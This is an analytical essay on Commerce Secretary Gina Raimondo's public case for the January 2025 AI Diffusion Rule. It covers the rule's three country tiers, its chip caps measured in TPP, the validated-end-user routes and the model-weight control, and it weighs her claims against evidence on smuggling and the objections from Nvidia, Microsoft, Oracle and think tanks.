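# Gina Raimondo's public case for the AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025

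## What the rule did and how Raimondo presented it

The AI Diffusion Rule put worldwide export controls on the chips that companies use to train and run the largest AI models. It also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and a closed model is one whose developer does not publish them. The Biden administration's Commerce Department released the rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo defended it in a call with reporters. She argued that the security risk required worldwide controls and that they would not apply to ordinary business. She also said that her department had consulted industry and left the next administration free to revise the rule.

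The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of Raimondo's department, writes and enforces US export controls, which require sellers to get a government license before shipping certain goods or technology abroad. In October 2022, BIS began requiring licenses to ship advanced chips, and some of the machines that make them, to China. The October 2023 update, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), extended the chip controls to more countries and to companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, wherever they operated. Both rounds targeted particular destinations and buyers, and covered even small numbers of chips. The AI Diffusion Rule also targeted large quantities of chips, wherever they went.

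### The license requirement and the three tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a license to export an advanced AI chip, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country, whatever the destination. The requirement also covered chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because Nvidia's best chips are made in Taiwan. BIS then made exceptions and set out how it would judge the remaining applications. Most of these provisions depended on which of three groups of countries, commonly called tiers, the buyer belonged to.

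The top tier held 18 close allies and partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Buyers there could receive chips without a license, through an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The exception depended on headquarters as well as location, so a data center in Germany with a Brazilian parent company did not qualify. A buyer also had to certify once that it would not pass the chips on to companies outside the group, or rent those companies enough computing power to train a model whose weights the rule controlled.

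Some of the coverage described the exemption for allies imprecisely. In *White House holds news briefing as Biden administration proposes new rules*, Boak and O'Brien (2025) wrote for the Associated Press that "roughly 20" allies would face no restrictions, then named 18. *Federal Government Announces New Export Restrictions on AI Tech*, from the broadcaster NTD, gives the number as 20. The list in the regulation has 19 entries, including the United States. The phrase "no restrictions" also leaves out the certificate.

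At the other end stood the countries under a US arms embargo, together with Macau. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of them, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For chips the rule changed nothing here: BIS would go on presuming that it should refuse a license. (A rule in the Federal Register (2026) has since eased the review of some direct exports to China and Macau.)

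Every other country, including Mexico, Israel, Switzerland and Portugal, fell into the middle tier. BIS would review applications to ship chips to a middle-tier country with a presumption of approval until that country reached its country cap, a fixed allowance of computing power. After that, BIS would apply a policy of denial.

### What the limits meant in chips

BIS set these allowances in a unit called Total Processing Performance, or TPP, because counting chips would ignore differences in their performance. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-center chip of the period, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. That is well above 4,800, the TPP at which the license requirement began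 (the threshold was lower for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area).

The smallest allowance was an exception for small orders, called Low Processing Performance. It let each recipient outside the arms-embargoed countries receive up to 26,900,000 TPP in a calendar year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. A university in Mexico could have bought 1,700 in 2025 and another 1,700 in 2026, and none would have counted against Mexico's cap. The exporter had to ship directly to the recipient, not through a distributor, and give BIS a certificate that the recipient was still under its limit. BIS defined the recipient as the ultimate parent company, so a large group could not claim 1,700 chips for each subsidiary.

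BIS set the country cap at 790,000,000 TPP, which equals 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. This was the total for 2025 through 2027 for all buyers in the country using ordinary licenses. The rule's preamble is confusing on this because it mentions at one point adding up the licenses of "a given calendar year", but the regulatory text counts cumulatively from 2025. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count, and those that broke down or left the country were subtracted from the total. A government that gave Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips could have its cap raised by up to 100 percent.

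Most reports gave the cap as 50,000 chips, a figure converted from total processing performance (TPP) that holds only for the H100. Chips with twice the H100's TPP would have reached the cap at 25,000 units, and BIS set the cap for three years in which chips were sure to get faster.

| Limit | TPP in the rule | In H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per recipient per calendar year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
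| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country cap with full government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per company and country, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same, from the start of 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

### Validated end users

The last two rows belong to a separate route for validated end users, which would have carried most of the very large projects. A validated end user is a company that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips for its data centers without a license for each shipment. The idea came from experience with the 2023 controls. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) recounts that those controls required the United Arab Emirates to seek licenses. The Emirati company G42 got its Nvidia chips only after months of talks,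 in which it agreed to divest from Chinese firms and remove its Huawei equipment. American officials wanted a standard procedure to replace such bargaining.

BIS had opened the program to data centers in October 2024, and the new rule split it in two. Companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 exempt countries could apply to become *universal* validated end users. A single approval let them build data centers anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, as long as at least 75 percent of their computing power stayed in the United States and the exempt countries and no more than 7 percent went to any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

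An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle tier, with at most 70,000 in any one country. Those 70,000 would have exceeded the country's entire cap, but they would not have counted toward it. Because the limits were percentages, they grew with the company's total.

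A *national* validated end user could have its headquarters in any country not under an arms embargo, but needed separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. Each company's allowance in each country rose on a fixed schedule, from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these numbers to keep such companies about twelve months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. These allowances also did not count toward the country cap, so a middle-tier country with several approved companies could in principle have hosted many times 50,000 chips.

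Approval required both kinds of company to have no ties to the militaries or intelligence services of arms-embargoed countries, report twice a year where their chips were, open their records to BIS, and meet federal standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting. National applicants also had to name their customers, and their government needed an arrangement with the US government.

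### The control on model weights

The rule created a new control on the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, because restricting chips would not stop a finished dangerous model from leaking. BIS used the amount of computation to estimate a model's ability, but conceded that better measures might be developed. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no model met the threshold when the rule came out.

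BIS would by default deny a license to any recipient headquartered outside the United States and the 18 exempt countries. Companies headquartered in those countries could store controlled weights in any country not under an arms embargo, as long as the facility met the security standards. The control also covered weights that foreign developers produced abroad on chips subject to US controls.

Two exclusions considerably narrowed the rule's control on model weights. It did not cover published weights, or any closed model less capable than the best published one, even if its training had passed 10^26 operations. The effective threshold would therefore have risen each time someone released a stronger open model. The control applied to possession of the weights, so the rule put no new limits on using a controlled model over the internet, through an app or a programming interface.

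If 50,000 H100s ran at 40 percent of their top speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, they would reach 10^26 operations in roughly two months. A single buyer that secured a country's entire cap could therefore have trained a model at the rule's threshold. BIS wanted to prevent middle-tier countries from keeping pace as the frontier moved beyond that threshold.

### In force from the first day

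News reports often misstated the rule's legal status and timetable. Boak and O'Brien wrote that the administration was "proposing" a framework, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule, which takes legal effect at once while the public may still comment and the agency may still change it. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. BIS counted chip exports against the country caps from January 13, and it told companies on its web page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that they could use the new license exceptions on publication.

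Companies had to comply with nearly all of the new restrictions from May 15, 2025, which was 120 days after publication and also the last day for comments. IndustryWeek's *US Announces New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports* has the rules taking effect in 120 days, which confuses the effective date with the compliance date. Axios (2025) wrote that companies had a year to comply, but only three paragraphs of the rule allowed that long, until January 15, 2026. They covered the physical and information security of data centers, cybersecurity for AI systems, and the vetting of staff. Raimondo drew this distinction correctly. ABC's report on her call, *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security* (Stoddart, 2025), quotes her as giving 365 days for "the standards at AI data centers". In practice, exporters never had to meet either deadline, because BIS told its officers on May 13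 not to enforce the rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records.

### The call with reporters

No full transcript of the call appears to be public, so Raimondo's words come from the reporters who listened. Axios, NTD and The Washington Times (2025) all report that she spoke to reporters on Sunday, January 12, but the fullest account, Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*, dates the call to January 13. Sunday is more likely, because officials commonly brief the press shortly before an announcement and, in ABC's headline, the announcement was still to come.

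Only Raimondo and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke on the record. Several other officials spoke on condition of anonymity. Some of the best-known arguments for the rule were not Raimondo's. Sullivan said that the rule would keep the training of frontier models in America and allied countries, and that it would make smuggling and remote access harder. An unnamed official estimated that American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones and warned that China would stockpile chips if Washington waited. Another unnamed official called the controls bipartisan, and a third told reporters that BIS had the staff and money to enforce them. Boak and O'Brien also quote further remarks that Sullivan made on Monday, so some of that week's coverage may not come from the call.

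Raimondo's written statement, which appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), is slightly more careful than what she said on the call. On the call she described a rule designed to "ensure" that the most advanced AI stayed out of adversaries' hands, while the written statement said the rule would "help ensure" it.

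According to Stoddart, she summarized the rule for reporters in three parts: "expanding and updating controls for advanced AI chips", adding new controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, and "imposing security conditions to safeguard critical technology and the largest AI clusters". She said the rule focused on the frontier, meaning the most advanced models and the largest groups of chips. She also mentioned exclusions for gaming chips and supply chains.

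The press release divides the rule in the same way. The outline is accurate, but it understates the change to chip controls. "Expanding and updating" meant moving from a list of suspect destinations to a worldwide license requirement, with a cap on what most countries could buy. Raimondo does not mention the country caps in the remarks that Stoddart and Export Compliance Daily quote.

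## Why Raimondo said worldwide controls were needed

Raimondo told reporters that the United States leads the world in AI and AI chip design and has to keep that lead. She said the risks to national security grow as AI becomes more powerful. NTD quoted her as saying that adversaries could use it "to run nuclear simulations, develop bioweapons, and advance their militaries". She argued that the most advanced technology therefore has to be kept from them.

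These premises support controls on China, Russia, Iran and the other countries under an arms embargo, but BIS had already imposed such controls in 2022 and 2023, including on sales to Chinese companies abroad. The requirement for those sales still applies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Raimondo's premises don't explain why a cloud company in Poland or Brazil should need a license too. To justify that, the argument also needs the premise that adversaries can get the technology through such countries. On this point, the main accounts of the call quote Sullivan and the unnamed officials, not Raimondo.

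### The dangers she named

Official assessments supported Raimondo's list of dangers. In the preamble to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the intelligence agencies' February 2024 threat assessment, which named military uses, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and easier access to weapons of mass destruction. BIS also cited an April 2024 Department of Homeland Security report, which concluded that AI might make such weapons easier for governments and private groups to develop. As an example, BIS described a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could give an amateur protocols and troubleshooting help. These are forecasts of what better models could do, and BIS cites no attack that has already happened in its discussion of these risks.

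Limits on chips would have reduced some of these dangers much more than others. An amateur who wants help with a pathogen needs access to one capable model rather than a large number of chips, and the rule did not restrict published weights or the online use of closed models. Governments were running nuclear simulations on supercomputers long before large language models existed. Chip controls can hinder such simulations, but the adversaries Raimondo had in mind were already under embargo.

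The military danger fits the rule better. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, defended the rule at a Washington think tank the day after its release. According to The National, he said all the chip controls were meant to impede China's ability to build large language models that could threaten the United States and its allies. He mentioned targeting, logistics, command and control, and autonomous warfare.

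Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told The Wire China that the military rationale was "a nice lie" and that the controls were really about economic competition. He argued that China's army would use AI however it liked, whether or not Nvidia could sell its H20 chip there. He is probably right about military software that runs on a modest number of chips, but his argument is less convincing for training a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of chips at once.

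### How chips could reach China through other countries

Sullivan named two routes on the call, smuggling and remote access. A smuggler buys chips in a country where the sale is legal and ships them on to China. With remote access, a Chinese company rents computing power from a data center abroad and uses it over the internet. According to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China*, an unnamed official also expected China to try to set up its own remote computing facilities in third countries.

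There is good evidence of smuggling. Gregory Allen, an export-control specialist, told the House science committee in written testimony that he had found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. Industry sources told him that large operations were smuggling H100s by early 2024. Allen also cites the news site The Information, which interviewed people in eight smuggling networks who showed evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China to get through an inspection.

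Nobody knows how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about a tenth of the AI training computing power China acquired that year, though the estimates range from 1 to 40 percent. CNAS extrapolated these figures from known cases with a probabilistic model.

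Epoch AI, a research group, later used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. It collected allegations from 2024 and 2025 of chips leaving the legal supply chain, then adjusted for false reports and undetected cases. It also estimated sales by the vendors and brokers who resell the chips inside China. Every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and their ranges overlap substantially. However, The Wire China quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

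Smuggling on the scale of the CNAS median would have been serious, since 140,000 chips, if all were H100s, are nearly three times the three-year cap that the rule set for a middle-tier country. When controls apply only to some countries, smugglers can move their buying to a country without them, and a worldwide license requirement addresses that weakness. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the aim as steering advanced chips into "narrow, auditable corridors". On the call, one of the unnamed officials similarly told reporters that the rule's structure would help the government monitor the global flow of chips.

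However, the exception for small orders would still have let smugglers obtain chips. If 83 front companies with separate owners had each bought about 1,700 H100s, they could have collected 140,000 in a year without a license. Smugglers who forge serial numbers would probably also sign false certificates.

The rule only partly limited remote access. It restricted what buyers in the exempt countries could rent out, and BIS (2025) added a "red flag" for cloud providers, a warning sign that obliges a seller to look more closely. A provider helping a company from outside those countries train a controlled model had to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. Both provisions covered only models above the 10^26 threshold, so they did not apply to a Chinese company that rented chips to train a smaller model or run one it already had. The country caps would have reduced the number of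 chips available for such a company to rent in middle-tier countries.

### The size of the lead, stockpiling and offshoring

Raimondo said that America led but did not say by how much. The unnamed official's figure of six to 18 months was for AI models, and the gap in chips was wider. When Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor, Raimondo dismissed the chip as "years behind what we have" (Hawkins and Diaz, 2024, *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'*). The controls were meant to use the larger lead in chips to protect the smaller lead in models.

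The official's range is hard to reconcile with the rule's own numbers. If China's models were only six months behind the frontier, an approved company in India, whose allowance would have kept it about twelve months behind, would have been further back than China, the policy's target. The comparison is rough, because BIS was measuring the size of clusters and the official was judging the quality of models.

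The same official cited Huawei to support the warning about stockpiling. Export Compliance Daily quotes the official as saying that the company had stockpiled enough chips for its telecom base stations "for years" before strict controls reached it. The first Trump administration restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, but Allen told The Wire China that companies kept selling to it from other countries, arguing that goods not shipped from the United States were not US exports. Washington widened its controls in 2020 to close that gap, claiming jurisdiction over foreign-made products that depended on American technology.

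Stockpiling is a weaker argument, though, for publishing the rule in January 2025. China could not legally buy the chips by then, so it could stockpile them only through the third-country routes that Sullivan described. The 120 days before compliance also left time for the rush of orders that the official feared. Counting shipments against the country caps from January 13 reduced the incentive to rush but did not remove it. Stored AI chips also lose value faster than parts for base stations, because each new generation is much better than the last.

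Sullivan also wanted to keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI from moving offshore, as chip and battery manufacturing had, with hundreds of billions of dollars needed to bring it back. This reason supports a worldwide cap better than any other that officials gave, because it would justify limiting a giant data center in the Persian Gulf even if no Chinese company ever had access to it. But it is largely an argument about where industry should be, in which friendly countries are competitors. The security case for it is that Washington has more control over a dangerous technology on U.S. or allied soil.

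### Nvidia's objection and Horowitz's trade-off

Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, rejected the security case entirely, writing in a statement that the rules "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would only weaken American competitiveness. One of his arguments was that they covered technology already common in consumer hardware. The claim that the rules would do nothing for security is hard to defend given the evidence of smuggling, and Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales at stake. It is plausible, however, that worldwide caps would have added little security beyond what BIS could achieve by pursuing smugglers harder, while costing much more.

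Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official under Biden who worked on the rule, told The Wire China that the more American technology is in circulation, "the higher the probability that tech is diverted to China". But he acknowledged that tighter restrictions create "potential market vacuums" that Chinese companies could in theory fill. For example, if a government in Southeast Asia cannot get enough Nvidia chips, it may build its data centers around Huawei's, and its developers will then write software for Huawei's systems.

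The seriousness of the second risk depends on whether China has chips to spare. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told lawmakers that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, well short of its own needs, in which case it could hardly have supplied other countries too. Two months later David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, complained that Biden's rules had assumed China could not supply them. But China may have plenty of chips in three years, and customers who have switched suppliers do not easily switch back.

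Sacks wrote in May 2025 that Washington must take "aggressive steps" against diversion, but that this should not stop legitimate sales to partners who met reasonable security conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule also had such conditions, so what he objected to was its limits on quantity.

Most outside analysts took positions between the two. FDD (2025) and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) both accepted the premise about third countries but not the rule as written. FDD, a think tank that favors a hard line on China, thought the rule was too rigid toward partners but expected China to exploit the gaps that rescinding it would leave. Carnegie, in an article on what should replace the rule, argued for keeping some form of country tiers while treating India, Israel and Poland better and doing more against smuggling.

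### What Raimondo said before and after

Raimondo's statements on export controls vary a good deal in tone. In December 2023, she told a defense conference in California, "We cannot let China get these chips. Period" (Martin, 2023, *'We cannot let China get these chips'*). She also warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip to get under the limit and the chip still enabled China to do AI, she would control it "the very next day".

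She had apparently been more accommodating in private. According to The Wire China, officials spent months in 2023 debating how powerful a chip Nvidia could sell to China. Raimondo's department proposed allowing one "basically equivalent" to the A800, which Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market to comply with the 2022 controls. Three other agencies and the White House overruled it. This detail comes from one unnamed person, and Raimondo did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. According to the same account, she supported the wider geographic reach of the October 2023 rules. If the account is accurate, she was more willing than her colleagues to let China have weaker chips, but not to let Chinese companies get around the limit from abroad.

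A year after the speech in California, Raimondo sounded quite different. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," she told The Wall Street Journal in an interview published three weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule came out (Ward and Fitch, 2024, *Raimondo*). She said that the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American semiconductor factories and research, "matters more than export controls". *Trying to Restrict China in Chips a Fool's Errand* (Saxena) repeats her description of the controls as "speed bumps". The fuller text, reposted in *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a 'Fool's Errand'* (Nenni), adds that she still thought it important to keep sensitive technology from Beijing.

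The radio program Marketplace asked her about the remark the day after the rule's release. In Marketplace's *Outgoing Commerce chief* (2025), she compared export controls to tugging on a competitor's shirt in a race, which slows the other runner a little, "but fundamentally, you have to outrun them". She also said the controls had "meaningfully slowed" China's progress in making leading-edge semiconductors. The Journal had paraphrased her as saying they had not held China back, so the contradiction may come from the reporters' wording.

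Raimondo returned to export controls in an undated McKinsey interview, *Gina Raimondo on bolstering US competitiveness*. Her doubt that President Trump will keep triple-digit tariffs places it after April 2025, when he raised tariffs on China above 100 percent. Her worry about the government taking stakes in companies probably places it after August, when the government took a stake in Intel. By then the Commerce Department had announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which she does not mention. She calls export controls the hardest part of her old job and says they have to be "precision strikes", covering only the most sophisticated chips and chipmaking equipment, where America is truly ahead. "Diffusion is the way to win in tech," she says, and she wants the world to run on American chips, models and data centers.

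A defender of Raimondo could argue that her positions are consistent. The United States can slow a rival while also running faster itself, and a delay of a year or two is worth having if AI is improving quickly. Her Journal interview was mainly about China's ability to make chips, which controls can only postpone. The AI Diffusion Rule instead restricted finished chips, which China could not yet make in sufficient numbers. "Precision", as she defined it for McKinsey, concerns which products to control, and the rule covered only the most advanced ones. Its large exceptions for allies and approved companies were meant to let American technology spread.

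A measure that only slows a rival is worthwhile if it imposes little burden, but this rule required licenses and caps for most of the world. Some of the cost would have fallen on American chipmakers, whose foreign sales help pay for the research that Raimondo said would win the race. She told Marketplace that controls should be as narrow as possible and should not deny companies revenue they need. It is hard to see how a cap on Poland met that standard unless a great many chips were being diverted through countries like it, and she did not make that case in any of these interviews.

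## Whether ordinary business and partner countries would be spared

Raimondo told reporters that the administration wanted "ordinary commercial business in AI to continue uninterrupted by this rule", according to CIO Dive. She added that the rule would enable "broad diffusion and sharing of the benefits with partner countries", Boak and O'Brien reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security was slightly more cautious in the rule's preamble, where it expected commerce to continue "largely unimpeded".

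Raimondo was mostly right that the rule covered few products, and she was right that it affected few orders. But the rule was not narrow when measured by the value of those orders or by the number of countries it restricted.

### Gaming chips and supply chains

"We've also been crystal clear that this does not apply to gaming chips," Raimondo said, according to The Washington Times (2025). She said the exemption covered even gaming chips that perform nearly as well as AI chips.

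The law, however, based the license requirement on a chip's performance, and the best gaming cards exceeded the threshold. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 performs about 660 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance of about 5,300, above the limit of 4,800. In October 2023, Nvidia itself listed the card among the products covered by that month's controls.

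BIS already had a license exception for powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers. It had applied to two groups of higher-risk countries, and the AI Diffusion Rule extended it to every country not under an arms embargo. A shop in Brazil could therefore have imported the best gaming cards, such as the RTX 4090, without a license, even though they were on the control list. For China, a related exception required exporters to notify BIS at least 25 days ahead.

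Ned Finkle of Nvidia wrote that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". An unnamed industry executive told Boak and O'Brien that the rule would limit access to chips already used for video games, despite the government's assurances. The gaming press was unsure at first. Laird wrote in *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions* that the RTX 4090 and the new RTX 5090 would probably fall under the rule.

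If Finkle meant that gamers or retailers would need licenses, the exception shows he was wrong. Nvidia's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that week supports this reading. It lists no GeForce gaming card among the products subject to the new requirement, although Nvidia did not present the list as complete. Tom's Hardware's *US AI Diffusion Policy may harm Nvidia's sales* (2025) also points out that the newest gaming cards are missing.

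He had a better case if he meant the underlying technology. Nvidia's list includes the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card built on the same chip design as the RTX 4090. A gamer in Warsaw could have bought an RTX 4090 with no paperwork, but an animation studio there that wanted ten RTX 6000 Ada cards would have had to give its supplier a certificate under the low-volume exception.

The list also weakens Raimondo's claim that the rule focused on the frontier. It includes the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, and the L4, a small data-center card with about an eighth of the H100's TPP. BIS could answer that a developer can train an advanced model with enough older chips, and that the rule was meant for large clusters. That defense is reasonable, but it makes the rule's narrowness depend on how many chips are involved rather than how advanced they are.

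Raimondo's statement about supply chains is more accurate. "Supply chain activities are explicitly excluded," she said, so that chips could move to wherever companies package or test them. The rule excluded them through a license exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. Under it, a private packaging plant in Malaysia could have received any number of H100s without a license, and none would have counted toward Malaysia's cap.

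The exception applied only if the plant did not belong to a government, the chips were not used there to train AI models, the finished products went to customers outside the arms-embargoed countries, and the exporter kept records of what entered and left each facility. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, had warned Raimondo that a hasty rule could fragment global supply chains, but it wrote the week before BIS released the text.

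### Small orders and large ones

BIS exempted orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer from the license requirement. Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025) quotes an unnamed White House official who told reporters that many countries had waited a long time for licenses, even for 64 chips, and that the rule would remove the requirement for small orders. The official also mentioned orders of 2,000 chips, but an order of 2,000 H100s would have exceeded the limit.

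The official's argument was right for countries such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. The 2023 controls had required a license there for even one advanced chip, so small buyers would have been better off. In Mexico and Poland, most buyers had needed no license before, so the same exception brought new paperwork, including a notice to BIS before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more. BIS estimated that the whole rule would add only about 800 submissions from companies, which suggests that it expected little disruption. That estimate excludes the losses from sales that the caps would have prevented.

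At an assumed price of $30,000 per H100, the low-volume exception would have covered about $51 million of chips per buyer per year. The summary of Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025) gives data-center revenue of $115.2 billion, out of $130.5 billion in total, for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It would take more than 2,200 purchases of $51 million to match the data-center revenue. This comparison overstates what was at risk, because the revenue includes networking equipment and sales in the United States and the exempt countries. But it shows why Nvidia cared little that the rule spared universities and hospitals.

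At the same price, a middle-tier country's three-year cap of 50,000 chips under ordinary licenses was worth about $1.5 billion. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI put twice that many, 100,000 H100s, into a single site in Memphis, but such sites were rare. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), 50,000 chips would be enough for much of the commercial use in most countries, since most data centers hold far fewer.

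Although Nvidia objected angrily to the rule in public, it gave investors no financial warning in its filing, according to TrendForce (2025). One likely reason is that demand for its best chips exceeded supply, so Nvidia could have sold elsewhere any chips it could not ship to a capped country. The caps would have hurt Nvidia more once supply caught up.

### Allies in the middle tier

Boak and O'Brien put the number of countries facing restrictions at 120, but about 150 United Nations members, with roughly five billion people, were neither exempt nor under an arms embargo. Buyers in most of these countries had generally needed no license before the rule.

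Many middle-tier countries were formal allies. The tier included 19 of NATO's 32 members and 16 of the European Union's 27. Ten other EU members were exempt. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, lists the remaining one, Cyprus, in the bottom tier with China and Russia.

EU officials objected on the day of the release, saying that selling advanced chips to EU members was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". BIS required an exempt country to have government measures against diversion and an environment in which companies would use advanced AI to further the interests it shared with the United States. Germany qualified and Poland did not, although both apply the same EU regulation on exports of sensitive technology. They may enforce it differently, and Germany has the larger AI industry, but BIS did not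 explain in the rule why it treated them differently.

Gibson Dunn infers that the US government thought the middle-tier governments had not yet adopted controls like its own on chips and computing power. The firm notes that the tier grouped close partners such as Israel and Singapore with countries that American officials usually treat as higher risks for evasion.

Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*, names Switzerland, Poland, Israel and Mexico among the close partners facing caps. Israel and India complained about their exclusion from the favored group, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The cap was the same for India as for Luxembourg, so it would have restricted some countries far more than others. Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100, and the Swiss could have built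 about four more machines like it by the end of 2027. India would probably have reached its limit quickly.

Some governments may have cared more about their ranking than about the number of chips they could buy. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, it criticized the rule for damaging relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to a statement quoted by Kharon. The administration had reason to exaggerate the damage because it was attacking its predecessor's policy, but the complaints from Israel and India show that there was some.

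Raimondo's phrase "broad diffusion" is partly defensible if she meant the diffusion of AI's benefits. A hospital in Portugal, for example, could have kept using American models over the internet without owning any chips. But BIS concedes in the rule's preamble that the full economic and social benefits of advanced AI will not be realized unless approved organizations abroad can obtain large quantities of chips or the models themselves.

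Partners might also have disliked depending on services that the US government could later restrict. CSIS expected middle-tier countries to build "a functional, mid-tier AI stack" of their own and gradually move away from American control. It also thought the rule would push them toward open models, because developers could avoid the control on model weights by publishing them.

### Why Microsoft and Nvidia reacted differently

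Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on January 13 that the company was "confident we can comply fully with this rule's high security standards" and still serve customers around the world. He did not quite endorse the rule, and in late February he asked the Trump administration to relax its limits on middle-tier countries. Still, Boak and O'Brien reported that the rule was unlikely to hinder the expansion plans of Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

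The reason was that all three could apply for universal validated end user status. The status still brought some delay, since a company had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new data center. It also favored size. Because a company could put no more than 7 percent of its own computing power in any one middle-tier country, it needed the equivalent of about 286,000 H100s worldwide before it could place 20,000 in Malaysia. (Defense One describes the 7 percent as a share of global AI capacity, which would have been far more generous.)

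A cloud company from India or the United Arab Emirates could get only national status, which came with fixed allowances, no matter how good its security was. Gibson Dunn notes that the criteria fill more than two pages of the Federal Register. Smaller American companies could also choose national status, which would have eased the problem of the 7 percent limit but required the same country-by-country approvals.

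Nvidia, by contrast, could not raise its sales limit by improving its own security, because validated status belonged to the company that owned the chips. If a Polish telecom company could not get a license, Nvidia might still have sold the chips to Microsoft for a data center in Poland. But that would have made Nvidia more dependent on a few very large customers, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google all design their own AI chips. Goldman adds that Nvidia was courting foreign governments as customers, including in the Middle East.

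Finkle accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes and stifle competition". His appeal to competition was odd, since he represented a company with more than 80 percent of the market for graphics chips. But the rule did steer business toward American and allied cloud companies, and it prescribed how they had to divide their computing power among countries. Gibson Dunn found no precedent for such a requirement in the export regulations.

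Oracle, which sells cloud computing, sided with Nvidia. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, predicted that the rule would be "one of the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". He objected that Washington was imposing "draconian new regulations" on commercial cloud services that it had largely left unregulated. Glueck wrote before BIS released the final text, but his objection also applies to that version. Oracle was a much smaller cloud provider than Microsoft or Amazon, so the percentage limits would have allowed it fewer chips in each country.

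John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned of lasting damage to the American economy from "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". That danger was some years away as long as China was short of chips itself. Outside the industry, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the rule.

### Carnegie's proposal to redraw the tiers

The Carnegie Endowment article appeared on May 8, 2025, when the Trump administration was preparing to repeal the rule. It argued for keeping the three tiers but moving many countries between them. The top tier would grow to include Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Iceland and the entire European Union. These countries posed little risk of smuggling and were important markets for American cloud companies. India would get a higher cap. Other governments would learn that they could earn a place in the top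 tier through a deal with Washington, a possibility the Biden rule did not mention.

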